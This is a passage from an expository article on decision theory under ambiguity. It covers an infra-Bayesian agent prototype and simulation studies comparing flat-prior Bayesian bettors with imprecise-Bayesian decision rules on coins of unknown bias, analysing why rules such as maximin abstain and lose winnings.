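Aryal and colleagues add that their agent takes the closed box for the right reason, unlike an evidential decision theory agent, which treats its own choice as evidence about what the box contains. They may be right, but both agents would take the closed box and earn the same, so comparing their rewards can't confirm this. Their method also found the best policies in a coordination game and in versions of *Death in Damascus*, where a predictor tries to be wherever the agent goes. Some of these games require randomised choices.

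Their remaining experiment checks the program. They gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single weighted prior and no ambiguity, then ran it beside an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same prior and random numbers. The two agents made identical choices throughout four bandit problems. This is good evidence that the prototype's updating contains no serious errors, at least when there is only one evaluator to update. So far, the prototype can handle only a finite number of outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, in problems where the agent's actions don't change the state of the world.

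### Betting on an unknown coin

In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis used coin simulations to compare a Bayesian player that has a single prior with *imprecise Bayesians*, which keep a set of priors and condition every member on the evidence. Keeping a set lets a player represent ambiguity, but they reported that it also made the player perform worse. The dilemma is how much performance to give up for a better representation of what one doesn't know.

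Each player in these simulations bets on a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. In each game of five tosses, the player watches four and then learns a price $\delta$, drawn at random between 0 and 1. It can buy a ticket for $\delta$ that pays 1 if the fifth toss lands heads, buy a ticket for $1-\delta$ that pays 1 if it lands tails, or abstain. The player remembers all earlier tosses, so it has seen 4 before its first bet, 9 before its second, and 4,999 before its thousandth.

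Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, ran 1,000 tests of 1,000 games for each of five biases: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. All the players faced the same tosses and prices. The ordinary Bayesian had a flat prior, so it followed Laplace's rule. The imprecise players had a set of priors that started with a range from 0.01 to 0.99. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, they allowed every probability of heads from

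$$\frac{1+h}{100+n} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{99+h}{100+n}.$$

Suppose 24 of 25 tosses have landed heads and a heads ticket costs 0.55. The flat-prior player's probability of heads is about 0.93, so it buys the ticket. The imprecise player's range is still 0.2 to 0.984. If it follows maximin, it values the heads ticket at 0.35 below its price and the tails ticket at 0.434 below its price, so it abstains.

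The imprecise players used different rules to choose from their range. The table shows how often each abstained when the coin's bias was 0.9, and the numbers for the other biases are almost the same.

| Player | Abstentions per 1,000 games |
|---|---|
| Flat-prior Bayesian | 0 |
| Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 1/4 on the worst case | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 25 |
| Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 3/4 on the worst case | 38 |
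| A rule adapted from Ellsberg's, with less weight on the worst case as the range narrows | 58 |
| Maximin | 77 |

Among the imprecise players, the optimistic version of Hurwicz's rule earned the most overall, though several other rules matched it when the coin was fair. Maximin earned the least and did poorly at every bias. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a short account of the original study by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, reports that some of the nine imprecise rules could match the flat-prior player at some biases, but none ever beat it. The gap was clearest when the coin was strongly biased, because even a few tosses of such a coin are informative.

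### How large the cost was, and where it came from

The maximin player abstains whenever the price falls inside its range. Since prices are uniformly random, the chance of this equals the width of the range, $98/(100+n)$. Adding up the widths over 1,000 games gives about 77 abstentions, the same number as in the simulations. About half of them come in the first 125 games.

We can estimate the winnings lost by abstaining in the same way. A player who knew that the bias was 0.9 would earn 0.41 per game on average, or 410 over a whole test. The maximin player misses about 8 of that, including almost 6 of the 20.5 available in the first 50 games. Abstaining therefore loses a large share of the possible winnings over a few dozen games, but only a small share over a thousand. The flat-prior player loses only about 0.15 over the whole test, by betting on the wrong side while its estimate of the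 bias is still rough.

The most successful imprecise player turns out not to be using its range at all. Let $l$ and $u$ be the ends of the range. Under the optimistic version of Hurwicz's rule, a heads ticket is worth $\tfrac14 l + \tfrac34 u - \delta$ and a tails ticket is worth $\delta - \tfrac34 l - \tfrac14 u$. The heads ticket is worth more exactly when

$$\delta < \frac{l+u}{2} = \frac{50+h}{100+n},$$

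and the better of the two tickets always has a positive value. This player therefore makes the same bets as a Bayesian with a single prior that starts at 0.5 and counts as much as 100 earlier tosses. *Ambiguity coherence and performance* gives an example with 8 heads in 9 tosses and a price of 0.7. The flat-prior player has a probability of 9/11, or 0.82, and bets on heads. The optimistic player's midpoint is 58/109, or 0.53, so it bets on tails. The difference between these two players shows the cost of a stubborn prior, and an ordinary Bayesian with the same stubborn prior would have paid it too.

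Slow learning also explains most of the maximin player's abstentions. Its range follows Walley's formula with $\lambda = 100$, where a higher $\lambda$ means that each prior in the set changes less in response to data. A player with $\lambda = 2$ would abstain only about 3 times in 1,000 games, even if it started with the full range from 0 to 1, which is wider than any player's in this comparison. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, its range would be 0.89 to 0.96, so it would buy the ticket at 0.55.

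Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis argue that a player with a less divergent set performs better but represents its ignorance less well. This trade-off holds if being ignorant includes being slow to trust the first few tosses. A player that only wants to start with a wide range can avoid it, because the range's starting width and the speed at which it narrows are separate choices.

*Ambiguity coherence and performance* reports a result that supports the same conclusion. One player built its range from *confidence intervals*, which contain the biases that a standard statistical test doesn't reject given the tosses so far. It used a very lenient test, with an error rate of 50%, and the optimistic version of Hurwicz's rule. Its range started as 0 to 1 and narrowed to 0.25 to 1 after a single head, whereas the slow set still allowed everything from 0.02 to 0.99. This player performed as well as the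 flat-prior player. However, someone can design a series of bets that it would accept one by one but that together are certain to lose money.

Changing how the range updates doesn't help if the range still narrows slowly. Radzvilas and colleagues tried Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines evidence by a different rule from Bayes'. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the Dempster–Shafer rule narrowed the range from 0.2–0.984 to about 0.206–0.976. The maximin player then abstained 76 times instead of 77, and profits were about the same for every decision rule.

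### A test of dropping implausible hypotheses

*Ambiguity coherence and performance* also tests Alpha Cut, a rule by which an agent drops hypotheses that gave the evidence too low a probability. The player using a cut-off of 0.75 and the optimistic version of Hurwicz's rule did no better than one that kept every hypothesis. This is surprising, since dropping hypotheses should speed up learning.

The way the simulated player applied the rule may explain this. The player took the range for heads on the next toss and raised the lower end to 0.75 times the upper end, then did the same separately for tails, instead of comparing how well the priors had predicted the past tosses. After 8 heads in 9 tosses, this gives a range of 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.69 to 0.92 for tails, which can't both be right. The player still bets on tails at a price of 0.7. According to the paper, such a player would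 also buy separate tickets on heads and tails at 0.6 each, for a certain loss of 0.2.

If the player had instead dropped each prior that gave the 9 observed tosses less than 0.75 times the highest probability any prior gave them, only priors strongly biased towards heads would have remained. Among priors with $\lambda = 100$, the player's probability for heads would have ranged from about 0.79 to 0.94, so it would have bet on heads, as the flat-prior player did. The simulations are therefore good evidence against the version of Alpha Cut they used, but weak evidence against the rule itself.

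### Did caution prevent losses?

A cautious player might accept a lower profit for less risk of losing money. Radzvilas and colleagues measured this risk by counting how often each player's running total was below zero. The flat-prior player's total was below zero least often. Minimax regret and the pessimistic version of Hurwicz's rule came close, while maximin was among the worst.

Maximin does worse on this measure because it misses early winnings. Every player that bets loses some of its bets, but the flat-prior player usually has earlier profits to cover a loss. The maximin player abstained in those earlier games, so a single lost bet can take its total below zero. The measure counts how often a player was behind, not by how much, and a player that never bet would have a perfect score. Still, the result shows that choosing the best worst case in each game doesn't guarantee the safest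 record over many games.

These conditions suited the flat-prior player. All the players knew that the tosses were independent and had a fixed bias, so none had a false model of the coin. The five biases were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, which is close to a flat prior. The prices were random, so they didn't depend on the players' beliefs.

The result would have been different if a seller who knew the bias had set the prices. Suppose the bias is 0.9 and the first four tosses include three heads. The flat-prior player's probability of heads is then 0.67, so at a price of 0.7 it bets on tails and loses 0.2 on average. The maximin player's range is 0.04 to 0.98, so it abstains and loses nothing. The seller could keep exploiting the flat-prior player in later games by setting each price between the player's estimate and the true bias, although the losses would shrink as the estimate improved.
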